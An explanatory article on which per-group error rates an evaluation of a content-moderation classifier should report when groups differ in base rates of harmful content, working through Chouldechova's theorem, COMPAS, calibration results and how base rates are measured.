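# Which error rates per group a moderation model's evaluation should report when groups differ in how much harmful content they contain

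## How a moderation model's errors are counted, and what the theorem says

A moderation model is a classifier that flags content as harmful under a written policy. Social platforms run these models on posts, comments and images, and chatbot companies use them to filter users' messages and the chatbot's answers. The policy defines what counts as harmful, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon, and everything else is benign. Every model makes mistakes, so evaluators run it on content that people have already judged and count how often its output differs from those judgements.

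Evaluators often want those counts by group, where a group is a set of items sorted by who wrote them, by the people they are about, or by language or dialect. They want this breakdown because a model with a good overall record may still remove one community's ordinary conversation far more often than another's, or leave one community less protected from abuse. Comparing groups is harder when they contain different shares of harmful items, as they often do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when the shares differ, an imperfect classifier, however well engineered, cannot have the same precision, the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. The paper is about scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, but the proof uses only counts, so it also applies to moderation. Whether it limits what an evaluation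 can report is a separate question.

### From a score to an error table

Most moderation models give each item a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flag every item that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more benign ones. Error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and the same model can have quite different rates on two platforms that use different thresholds.

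Once people have labelled a sample of items as harmful or benign, each item falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and on whether the model flagged it. The four counts make up the error table, which machine learning researchers usually call a confusion matrix. Take 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
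| Benign | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group's items that are harmful, here 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. Every other rate divides one cell by a total, and most confusion about these figures comes from losing track of which total is being used.

Two of the rates have a row total as their denominator. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the model flags, here 400 out of 8,000, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it does not flag, here 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. The share of harmful items that it does flag, here 80%, is its recall, or true positive rate.

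Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged items that are harmful (1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%). Its denominator is the total of the flagged column. The error rate for the passed column is the false omission rate, the share of passed items that are harmful (400 out of 8,000, or 5%).

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call the row errors "conditional procedure error", because they start from what the item really is and measure what the procedure did with it. They call the column errors "conditional use error", because whoever uses the output sees only the prediction and wants to know how far to trust it. The 400 wrongly flagged posts in this table are 5% of the benign posts and 20% of the flagged ones, so the false positive rate is 5% even though one flag in five is wrong.

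All of this assumes the labels are correct. Chouldechova had a similar reservation about criminal records, since some people who reoffend are never caught. If the police catch one group's offenders more often than another's, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

### Two groups and two models

In this example, the table above describes group A. Group B also has 10,000 posts, but its base rate is 5%, so 500 are harmful and 9,500 are benign. Models X and Y produce the same error table for group A and differ only in how they classify benign posts in group B.

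| | Group A, both models | Group B, model X | Group B, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful and missed | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Benign and flagged | 400 | 100 | 475 |
| Benign and passed | 7,600 | 9,400 | 9,025 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 45.7% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1.05% | 5% |

Model X has the same precision in both groups, a property called predictive parity. In each group, four in five flagged posts are harmful. But the model is nearly five times as likely to flag a benign post from group A as a benign post from group B.

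Model Y has equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the groups. Researchers call this equalised odds, and Chouldechova calls it error rate balance. In either group, a benign post has a 5% chance of being flagged and a harmful post has an 80% chance. The trade-off is low precision in group B, where more than half of the flags are wrong.

Model Y's precision is lower in group B because a smaller share of that group's posts are harmful, even though the model detects harmful posts equally well in both groups. In each group it flags 80% of harmful posts and 5% of benign ones, so a flag is 16 times as likely for a harmful post as for a benign one. Group A has one harmful post for every four benign posts, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 4 to 1 that a flagged post is harmful, which is a precision of 80%. Group B starts from odds of about 0.053, and the same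 multiplication gives odds of 0.84 to 1, which is a precision of 45.7%.

Berk and colleagues isolate this effect with two invented parole tables. In the table for women, half the parolees fail, the false positive and false negative rates are both 40%, and 40% of the predictions of failure are wrong. The table for men doubles the counts in the row of actual failures and changes nothing else. Both error rates stay at 40%, but the share of failure predictions that are wrong falls to 25%.

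### The identity behind the theorem

The relation between the rates is exact and takes only a few lines to derive. Let a group have n items and a base rate of p. The figures in brackets are for group A.

1. The group has p × n harmful items (2,000) and (1 − p) × n benign ones (8,000).
2. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the harmful items, so it catches (1 − FNR) × p × n of them (1,600).
3. A share PPV of the flagged items is harmful and a share 1 − PPV is benign. For each harmful item it catches, the model therefore flags (1 − PPV)/PPV benign ones (0.25).
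4. Multiplying the second line by the third gives the number of benign items flagged: (1 − FNR) × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV (400).
5. The false positive rate is that number divided by the number of benign items, (1 − p) × n. The n cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate equals the number of harmful items per benign item (the base-rate odds), times the number of wrong flags per right flag, times the share of harmful items caught. For group A this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. For group B under model X it is 0.0526 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 1.05%.

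Now hold precision and the false negative rate equal across two groups. The second and third factors are then the same in both, and the false positive rates must stand in the ratio of the base-rate odds. Here that ratio is 0.25 to 0.0526, or 4.75. (It is not 4, the ratio of the base rates themselves, though the two come close when harmful content is rare in both groups.)

The ratio does not depend on how good the model is. If precision rises to 95% in both groups and the false negative rate falls to 5%, the false positive rates fall to 1.25% in A and 0.26% in B. The gap shrinks from about four percentage points to one, but a benign post in group A is still 4.75 times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. A team of human moderators with equal precision and equal false negative rates in both groups would produce the same ratio.

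An operator might prefer to let the false negative rate differ between groups and keep precision and the false positive rate equal. With these base rates, that can be impossible. Suppose the operator wants 80% precision and a 5% false positive rate in both groups. In group B, 5% of 9,500 benign posts is 475 wrong flags. At 80% precision, wrong flags are a fifth of all flags, so the model would have to catch 1,900 harmful posts, but group B has only 500.

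Precision and false positive rates can both be equal across the groups only at much lower false positive rates. If the model caught every harmful post in group B, 80% precision would allow 125 wrong flags, a false positive rate of 1.32%. At the same precision and false positive rate in group A, the model would catch about 421 of the 2,000 harmful posts and miss the other 79%. So even with a model that misses nothing in group B, the operator could equalize both measures only by missing most of the harmful posts in group A, which has more of them.

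### Chouldechova's theorem and the COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova showed that if a classifier at a given threshold has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, then its false positive rates, its false negative rates, or both must differ between the groups. This follows directly from the identity.

The theorem was prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe developed to help American courts judge whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* tabulated errors for defendants in Broward County, Florida, treating any score above "low" as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants had a flag. Among those with a new arrest, 27.99% of Black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants had no flag. Northpointe answered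 that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and precision in ProPublica's own tables was fairly similar, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica replied that the results looked very different from the standpoint of defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. Chouldechova showed how both sets of figures could be right. The base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so predictive parity made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but it did not determine the size of the imbalance that ProPublica found. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate is 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the base-rate odds, 1.38 from the higher catch rate among Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher precision. A later ProPublica article, *Bias in Criminal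 Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reported that the bias arises inevitably from the test's design, which is true of some gap but not of the particular figures ProPublica found.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changed the predictive values substantially but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The false negative rate is computed only among reoffenders and the false positive rate only among non-reoffenders, so both barely change if the surplus reoffenders resemble the rest. Precision is the share of people predicted to reoffend who actually do, so it depends on the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders in the data.

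When base rates differ, a classifier must let precision, the false positive rate or the false negative rate differ between groups, and Chouldechova considers each option. Model X lets the false positive rates differ. Model Y lets precision differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in at least some cases. Letting only the false negative rates differ was impossible for group B at a 5% false positive rate. It is possible for COMPAS, but equal precision and equal false positive rates would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

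The theorem has two exceptions. The first is equal base rates, which make the first factor of the identity the same in both groups, so that equal precision and equal false negative rates imply equal false positive rates. The second is a model with no false positives. People usually cite a perfect model here, but the proof that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give in the textbook chapter *Classification* requires only a false positive rate above zero. A model that never flags a benign post has 100% precision and a zero false positive rate in every group, even if it misses, for example, 60% of the harmful posts in each. A filter that flags only exact copies of posts already judged harmful comes close to this. The exception is of little practical use for a model that has to interpret new text.

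Papers define "predictive parity" differently. Chouldechova uses it for equal precision alone, while Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require equal false omission rates. Model X meets the first definition but not the second, because 5% of the posts it passes in group A are harmful, compared with only 1.05% in group B.

### The corresponding result for scores

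Besides comparing scores with a threshold, operators use them directly, for instance to decide which posts a human moderator reviews first. They then want a given score to mean the same thing in every group. A model is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share s of the items with score s is harmful. For example, 70% of the posts scored 0.7 in group A are harmful, and the same is true in group B.

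A group's implied threshold is the probability that an item from that group is harmful when its score is exactly at the threshold. With a calibrated score and a single threshold, the implied threshold is the same in every group. When calibration fails, a single threshold can hold one group to a stricter standard than another.

Calibration generally doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the only scores above it are 0.6 and 0.9. If one group's flagged posts divide evenly between the two scores, precision for that group is 75%. If nine in ten of another group's flagged posts score 0.6, its precision is 63%, even though every score is accurate. Precision averages over all posts above the threshold, and groups differ in how their scores are distributed there. Benger and Ligett point out that even a score equal to the true probability of harm has this problem.

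Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for benign items in each group, and the same average score for harmful items in each group. The last two generalise equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates to scores with no threshold applied.

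The proof is short enough to run on the example. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of harmful posts in it, because the posts with score s contribute s each and a share s of them is harmful. Write x for the average score of benign posts and y for the average score of harmful ones, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then

Group A: 8,000x + 2,000y = 2,000, so x = (1 − y)/4

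Group B: 9,500x + 500y = 500, so x = (1 − y)/19

Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If prediction is imperfect, at least one of the two averages must differ between the groups. For example, if harmful posts average 0.6 in both groups, calibration requires the benign average to be 0.1 in group A and about 0.02 in group B.

This holds however the operator produces the score, even if the score uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Allowing small deviations from the conditions therefore doesn't remove the conflict when base rates are as far apart as 20% and 5%.

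*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that a calibrated score can give groups equal false positive and false negative rates once the operator applies a threshold. Neither of the two theorems rules this out, because Chouldechova's places all its conditions on the flags, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues places all its conditions on the scores. People are therefore wrong when they summarize the theorems, as they often do, as showing that calibration and equal error rates cannot coexist.

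Reich and Vijaykumar show that a classifier can come from thresholding a calibrated score exactly when, in every group, precision is at least as high as the threshold and the share of harmful items among those passed is below it. Model Y meets this test for any threshold above 5% and up to 45.7%. One such score gives each post the share of harmful posts among those in its group that got the same decision. Flagged posts in group A score 0.80 and passed ones 0.05; in group B the values are 0.457 and 0.011. This score is calibrated within groups, and a threshold of 0.3 reproduces model Y's decisions exactly. It is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because the average score of harmful posts differs between groups, at 0.65 in group A and 0.37 in group B.

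An operator might reasonably doubt that an ordinary model would behave like model Y, whose constructed score has only two values per group. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* supports this doubt by proving that a calibrated model must produce unequal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision when base rates differ, provided that the two groups' score distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio. Roughly, this condition means that group A's share of the posts grows steadily as the score rises. The paper also gives lower bounds on the gaps in the two error rates. Model Y's score doesn't meet the condition because its four values alternate between the groups: B at 0.011, A at 0.05, B at 0.457 and A at 0.80.

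## What the theorem limits and what it leaves open

The theorem limits which rates can be equal across groups, but an evaluator can still publish all of them. The table for models X and Y gives precision, the false negative rate and the false positive rate for both groups, even though their base rates differ. ProPublica's tables likewise contained the precision figures that supported Northpointe's reply. An evaluator who cites the theorem as a reason to report only one rate is therefore mistaken, though a related argument about pass marks is much stronger.

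### Rebuilding the error table

An error table has four counts, so four independent figures are enough to reconstruct it, such as group size, base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate. For group B under model Y, these are 10,000 posts, 5%, 5% and 20%.

1. A base rate of 5% means 500 harmful posts and 9,500 benign ones.
2. The model misses 20% of the 500, so it misses 100 and flags 400.
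3. It flags 5% of the 9,500, so it flags 475 benign posts and passes 9,025.

These four figures determine every other rate, including precision, which is 400 out of 875, or 45.7%. A report that gives them should still state precision, since few readers will calculate it.

The calculation also runs backwards. An operator might be happy to publish error rates but reluctant to say how much of a group's content is harmful. Rearranging Chouldechova's identity gives the base rate anyway:

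p/(1 − p) = FPR/(1 − FNR) × PPV/(1 − PPV)

For group B under model Y, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.8 × 0.457/0.543, or 0.0526. That is one harmful post for every 19 benign ones, a base rate of 5%. Anyone who has all three published rates can therefore calculate the base rate of the labelled sample. That base rate may differ from the platform's if evaluators sought out extra harmful posts.

Rounding can make the recovered base rate very imprecise. Model X's false positive rate in group B is 1.05%. If the report prints it as 1%, readers know only that it is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the base rate they recover could be anywhere from 2.4% to 7%. The method also fails for a model with no false positives, because 100% precision and a zero false positive rate fit any base rate. Readers also can't work out the group's size from any combination of rates. Printing the four counts avoids all these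 problems.

### What the counts leave out

Error counts don't include the posts' scores, so two models with the same error table can need different fixes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If model Y's 475 wrongly flagged posts in group B all scored between 0.50 and 0.55, raising the threshold slightly would clear them, perhaps without missing much more harmful content. If they all scored above 0.9, the operator would need a better model.

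Posts far from the threshold can also change the rates. If group B posts another 9,500 birthday greetings and the model correctly passes them all, the group's false positive rate halves to 2.5%, while its precision and false negative rate stay the same. The users whose posts the model wrongly flagged are no better off. Researchers call this sensitivity to easy cases infra-marginality. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* illustrates it with a hypothetical county where police arrest many more Black residents for minor offences. The extra low-risk defendants bring down the false positive rate for Black defendants, so discriminatory policing makes the risk score look fairer.

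Severity is missing too. Model Y misses 100 harmful posts in group B, and these could be mild insults or credible threats.

The table also can't show whether its labels are right. For example, annotators might misread group B's dialect and wrongly label as harmful 100 of the 400 posts in the "harmful and flagged" cell. Correcting those labels would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 6.0% and the false negative rate from 20% to 25%, and lower precision from 45.7% to 34.3%, without any change in the model's decisions.

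### Where a choice is unavoidable

The case for letting the theorem shape the report starts from the fact that most readers look at a headline figure and at whether the model passed. If the pass mark requires equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, then when base rates differ it fails every model that catches some harmful posts and flags some benign ones. A model that makes a tenth as many errors as another still fails, so the test cannot help anyone choose between them. Whoever sets the pass mark has to drop one of the requirements or tolerate a gap between groups.

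The metric a report leads with also affects which model readers think is fair, even if the full table appears further down. If the report leads with precision, model X looks fair and model Y looks unfair to group B. If it leads with false positive rates, Y looks fair and X looks unfair to group A.

This argument seems right about pass marks and headlines, but it is no reason to leave any rate out of the body of the report. If anything, it is a reason to include them all, so that readers can see what the chosen test doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't settle which demand to drop. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the choice between X and Y depends on whether wrongful removals or unreliable flags do more damage in the given setting.

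Adding more parity tests won't prove that a model is fair either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, even if base rates are equal. Most such criteria compare an average between groups, and a finite list of averages can match while the underlying data differ. For example, two groups might have identical error tables, with the wrongful flags falling on news reports about violence in one and on jokes in the other. The violated criterion need not be one that anybody cares about, but the result is still a good reason to describe a model as having "passed these tests" rather than as "fair".

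### Which demands a model can meet together

A model can have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, as model Y shows. It is less clear whether an operator can achieve both using a score that is calibrated within groups. Applying a single threshold to such a score usually produces different error rates for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Whichever threshold is applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

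One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. This can always bring one of the two error rates close to equality, but equalizing both is harder. Each group has a ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful posts flagged against the share of benign posts flagged as the threshold moves. As the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points out, both rates can be exactly equal only if the two groups' curves meet, which is unlikely in practice.

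Randomisation gets around this. A 2016 method by Hardt, Price and Srebro draws each group's threshold at random from a chosen set, which lets the operator lower the better-served group's results to match the other's. Matsui Smola and Smola measured which group's results got worse, using three datasets, each split ten ways. They scored decisions by the share of actual positives caught minus the share of negatives wrongly flagged. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict kept the best score any threshold could give it, and only the easier group's score fell. For moderation, that could mean deliberately missing more abuse in one language because the model is worse at another. Separate thresholds also mean that two posts with the same probability of harm can get different decisions because they come from different groups.

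Reich and Vijaykumar keep one threshold for everyone and adjust the calibrated scores instead. This again leaves precision unequal between groups, and it requires reassigning some scores at random. Their method assumes that the operator starts with a well-calibrated score and that both groups can reach the same pair of error rates. Their condition on precision also sets a minimum accuracy for the model at each threshold.

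In the running example, the threshold is harder to meet in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's flag rate for harmful posts must be at least 19 times its flag rate for benign ones, and Model Y's is only 16 times. A model that caught 80% of harmful posts would need a false positive rate of 4.2% or less in both groups. At a threshold of 0.8, that limit drops to 1.05%, and a model exactly at the limit would have a precision of 80% in group B and 95% in group A.

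Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method on real data. On COMPAS scores, it removed the gaps in both error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a simulated lending task, they equalised only the share of creditworthy applicants who got loans. That share went from 79.5% in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated group to 72.7% in both. The lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532 on the paper's scale, a fairly small increase, but some creditworthy applicants in the more educated group no longer got loans.

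An operator who cares more about what a decision means to the person using it might require equal precision and equal false omission rates across groups. Benger and Ligett show how to achieve both when the groups' scores allow it, generally by randomising decisions in at least one group. On American credit scores, this reduced overall accuracy only from 88.2% to 86.8%. They also find the solution closest to equalised odds, and note that the requirement is harder to meet with more groups.

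With base rates of 20% in group A and 5% in group B, however, equalizing precision and the false omission rate can have severe side effects. The shared false omission rate has to be below 5%, because the posts the model passes in group B must be harmful less often than group B's posts overall. If both groups have 80% precision and a 4% false omission rate, the model catches 84% of harmful posts in group A but only 21% in group B. A report that showed only precision and false omission rates would make the model look equal across the two groups.

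### Calibration with one error constraint

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Reich and Vijaykumar. They prove that a score calibrated within groups can satisfy only one equal-error constraint unless it predicts perfectly. The two papers don't conflict, because Pleiss and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues, average the scores without applying a threshold. Their false positive rate is the average score of benign items, and their false negative rate is the average amount by which harmful items fall short of a score of 1.

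The equations in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof imply that the second average is four times the first in group A and 19 times the first in group B, so at most one of the two averages can be the same in both groups.

Suppose harmful posts receive an average score of 0.6 in group A and 0.7 in group B, and the operator can't improve the model for group A. To equalise these averages, the method of Pleiss and colleagues worsens the scores in group B by picking about 15% of the group's posts at random and giving each a score of 0.05, the group's base rate, regardless of content. The scores remain calibrated because 5% of a random selection is harmful, and the average for harmful posts falls to 0.6. But a death threat among the selected posts now scores 0.05 and passes moderation. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method equalises the averages with fewer errors, and they say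 they are unhappy with the result.

Sometimes even one constraint is impossible to meet. If harmful posts in group A average 0.6 and benign ones average 0.1, benign posts in group B cannot also average 0.1. A calibrated score that uses no information about the posts gives every post in group B 0.05, and any better score gives the benign ones a lower average. The benign averages could match only if group A's harmful average rose to at least 0.8. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem when they tried to equalise the average scores of non-reoffenders on COMPAS. Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded on COMPAS because they equalised the error rates of the flags and left the average scores unequal.

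Matsui Smola and Smola give a formula that helps in setting a tolerance. For any calibrated score, the gap in base rates multiplied by the sum of group A's two average errors equals a weighted average of the gaps between the groups in those two errors. The weights are group B's shares of harmful and benign posts. Here the base-rate gap is 0.15 and group A's errors are 0.4 and 0.1, so the weighted average is 0.075, and at least one gap must be 7.5 percentage points or more. No calibrated score with this much error in group A could meet a five-point tolerance on both gaps. The sum of group A's errors would have to fall from 0.5 to 1/3 before any could.

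A tolerance on gaps between groups is also not enough by itself, because an operator can close a gap by making the model less accurate for one group, for example by randomly withholding its scores. Readers can detect this only if the evaluation reports each group's error rates.

### What a small tolerance permits

Most evaluators would not demand exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate each differ slightly between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy the identity. The count was 3,640 when the rates had to be equal and 199,314 when each could differ by up to ten points. With a five-point limit, there were many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both base rates were near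 50%.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) takes this as evidence that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs. That may be fair for groups with similar base rates near 50%, but groups in moderation often don't fit that description, and the conclusion also depends heavily on how the tolerance is expressed. The table below assumes 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both groups.

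| Base rates, A and B | FPR in A | FPR in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 20% | 13.3% | 6.7 points | 1.5 |
| 20% and 5% | 5% | 1.05% | 3.95 points | 4.75 |
| 2% and 0.5% | 0.41% | 0.10% | 0.31 points | 4.06 |

The second row is model X, which passes a five-point tolerance on all three rates despite its high ratio. The third row passes more easily. When harmful content is rare, a reasonably precise model flags so few benign posts that the difference in false positive rates must be tiny, so nearly every such model meets a five-point limit on it. The first row fails, although its ratio is by far the smallest. It would pass if precision were 82% in A and 78% in B, which would cut the difference in false positive rates to 2.5 points. Spreading the imbalance over several rates in this way makes near-parity possible. In the second row, the same adjustment only lowers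 the ratio to 3.7.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses ratios, though it notes that most work on fairness uses absolute differences. A report has to specify which it uses, because ratios and differences can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Bell and colleagues count each combination of rates as a model, and they vary the rates in one-point steps, so their count excludes a false positive rate of 0.41%. In a second experiment, they searched five real datasets for selections of items that met their parity constraints, with 30% of each selection wrong. The search used the true labels, so it shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model trained on the available features would find it.

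Even with that advantage, the search found no suitable selection for base rates of 10.7% and 4.3%, or of 27.0% and 8.6%, which are not far from the running example. For 48.7% and 44.3%, it succeeded regardless of how many items it had to select. With 70% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both groups, groups with the first pair of base rates would have false positive rates only 2.6 points apart. A five-point limit would allow that difference, so the experiments appear to have used a stricter one.

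Lower bounds give the smallest gap in error rates a model could have between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* derives such bounds by assuming that the score has the same meaning in both groups, with higher scores indicating more risk, and that its distributions satisfy the likelihood-ratio condition. An evaluator can check both assumptions on the model's output. At any given threshold, at least one of two bounds on the ratio of the groups' error rates must hold. If 20% of group A's content and 5% of group B's is harmful, either group B's false negative rate is at least 4 times group A's (20% / 5%), or group A's false positive rate is at least 1.19 times group B's (95% / 80%). These are the ratios of the groups' harmful and benign shares, respectively.

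Several software toolkits for fairness testing compute such ratios, and some specify that a fair model's ratios must lie between 80% and 125%, a range taken from American discrimination law. The bound of 1.19 falls inside that range, so it doesn't show that every model meeting the assumptions would fail. With base rates of 2% and 0.5%, the bound on false positive rates is only 1.015. For rare harms, the bound gives almost no information about how large the gap will be, and a real gap can be far above the minimum, as model X's ratio of 4.75 shows.

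The paper advises against using the bounds to set expected ranges. It also argues that gaps in these rates are very poor measures of unfairness when groups' risk distributions differ, which is a reason not to treat a gap alone as proof of unfairness. However, the paper says its results do not excuse anyone from checking how a model performs for each group.

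## Defining the groups and measuring their base rates

Before measuring a model's performance for each group, evaluators have to decide whether to group posts by author, by the people the posts mention or attack, or by language or dialect. The choice determines who suffers from each kind of error, so the same error table can describe very different situations.

### Whom each error hurts

In the running example, the model wrongly flags 400 of group A's benign posts and misses 400 of its harmful ones. If group A is a set of authors, the wrong flags silence its members. The missed posts are abuse by members of A, and they hurt their targets, who could belong to any group. A high false negative rate for a group of authors therefore means that the model misses a large share of the abuse they write, and gives little information about how well the model protects them. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar,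 Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which describes methods developed at Facebook, draws the same distinction for spam filters. A false positive mainly harms the publisher, and a false negative harms the people who see the spam.

If group A is the set of posts about Muslims, the 400 missed posts are attacks on Muslims that stay online. The wrong flags remove harmless posts that mention Muslims, including some by Muslims answering abuse or describing their own lives and some by journalists or neighbours. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) warns that such removals can block replies to hate speech and drive the affected users away. The table doesn't record who wrote the posts, so we can't tell from it how far the wrong flags silence Muslims themselves.

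When groups are defined by language, wrong flags and missed harmful posts largely affect the same community, because most people read posts in the language they write in. Grouping by dialect is more like grouping by author, because the dialect's speakers have their posts wrongly flagged, but anyone who reads the wider language may see the harmful posts the model misses.

| Grouping | Whom a wrong flag hurts | Whom a missed post hurts |
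|---|---|---|
| Author | The group's members, as writers | The people attacked, in any group |
| People mentioned | Anyone who writes about the group, often its members | The group |
| Language | Its speakers, as writers | Its speakers, as readers and targets |
| Dialect | Its speakers, as writers | The people attacked, in any group |

To cover both silencing and protection, a report therefore needs at least two groupings. It needs false positive rates by author or dialect to measure silencing, and false negative rates by the people attacked to measure protection.

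If an evaluator groups posts by the people they attack, the groups contain no benign posts. For *HateDay*, a dataset of 240,000 tweets, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators name a target only when a tweet was hateful. An evaluator can therefore calculate a target group's false negative rate but not its false positive rate or base rate. To make all three possible, annotators have to record whom every post mentions, including the benign ones. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers which genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities each of 450,000 online comments referred to. People can recognise that a comment about same-sex marriage concerns gay people, which a list of identity words would miss. A comment can mention several groups, so the group counts don't add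 up to the total number of comments.

Author groups are harder to form because platforms seldom know their users' race, religion or sexual orientation. Bakalar and colleagues warn that inferring these traits is likely to misclassify far more people than asking them would. Researchers often use dialect as a stand-in for race, but *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's inferred dialect and its author's self-reported race. A report that sorts posts by dialect should therefore label the groups as dialects rather than races.

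### Where a base rate comes from

The most direct way to measure base rates is to label a random sample of live traffic. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages from a single day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled every tweet under Twitter's hate speech policy at the time. The share of hateful tweets was 0.60% in French, 0.50% in Turkish, 0.32% in Spanish, 0.25% in both Arabic and German, 0.19% in English, 0.12% in Indonesian and 0.11% in Portuguese. The highest share is more than five times the lowest, so a model with equal precision and equal false negative rates in French and Portuguese would be 5.7 times as likely to flag a benign French tweet as a benign Portuguese one.

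The drawback is that annotators had to read 30,000 Portuguese tweets to find 32 hateful ones, so even this large sample gives an imprecise base rate. The sample also covers only one day on one platform.

Base rates also depend on the policy used to define hate, and they mean little without it. *HateDay* sampled tweets from the same day but counted attacks on political groups as hate, which Twitter's policy did not. It found a base rate of 1.0% for German, four times the later figure, and 0.3% for Indonesian. Political hate made up as much as 66% of German hate. The ratio between the two languages' base rates was over 3 under the broader definition and 2 under Twitter's.

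Benchmarks are a second source of base rates, but a poor one, because their makers choose the mix of posts. To find enough abuse to study, researchers often search for posts that contain particular words. One widely used dataset from 2017 began with terms from a hate speech lexicon, and annotators labelled 83% of its 24,783 tweets hateful or offensive. By contrast, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Keyword searches also skew the mix of groups. The 2017 dataset over-represents African American English because some of the search terms are common in that dialect.

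Other operators have labels only for posts that moderators reviewed or users appealed, and these labels can't supply a base rate. If moderators review only what model X flags, they find that 80% of the reviewed posts are harmful in both groups, which hides the difference between the true base rates of 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Appeals skew the sample further because users decide whether to make them. Suppose that in both groups, a tenth of the users whose posts were rightly flagged appeal. Of those whose posts were wrongly flagged, half appeal in group A but only a fifth in group B. Then 44% of A's appealed posts are harmful, against 67% of B's, even though B's true base rate is a quarter of A's.

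Removal records also undercount harmful content. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets from that day in 2022 were still online five months later, so counting only removed tweets would have missed that 80%.

### Base rates in Civil Comments

Civil Comments, a public dataset of the comments that Borkan and colleagues labelled, gives base rates by the people mentioned. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone want to leave the conversation, a much broader category than hate speech. The last column applies Chouldechova's identity to these base rates to show what each group's false positive rate would be, relative to the rate for all comments, if precision and the false negative rate were the same for each group as for all comments.

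| Comments that mention | Number | Share toxic | Relative FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | 1.0 |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.68% | 1.8 |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.03% | 2.0 |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% | 3.1 |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% | 3.4 |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.38% | 4.6 |

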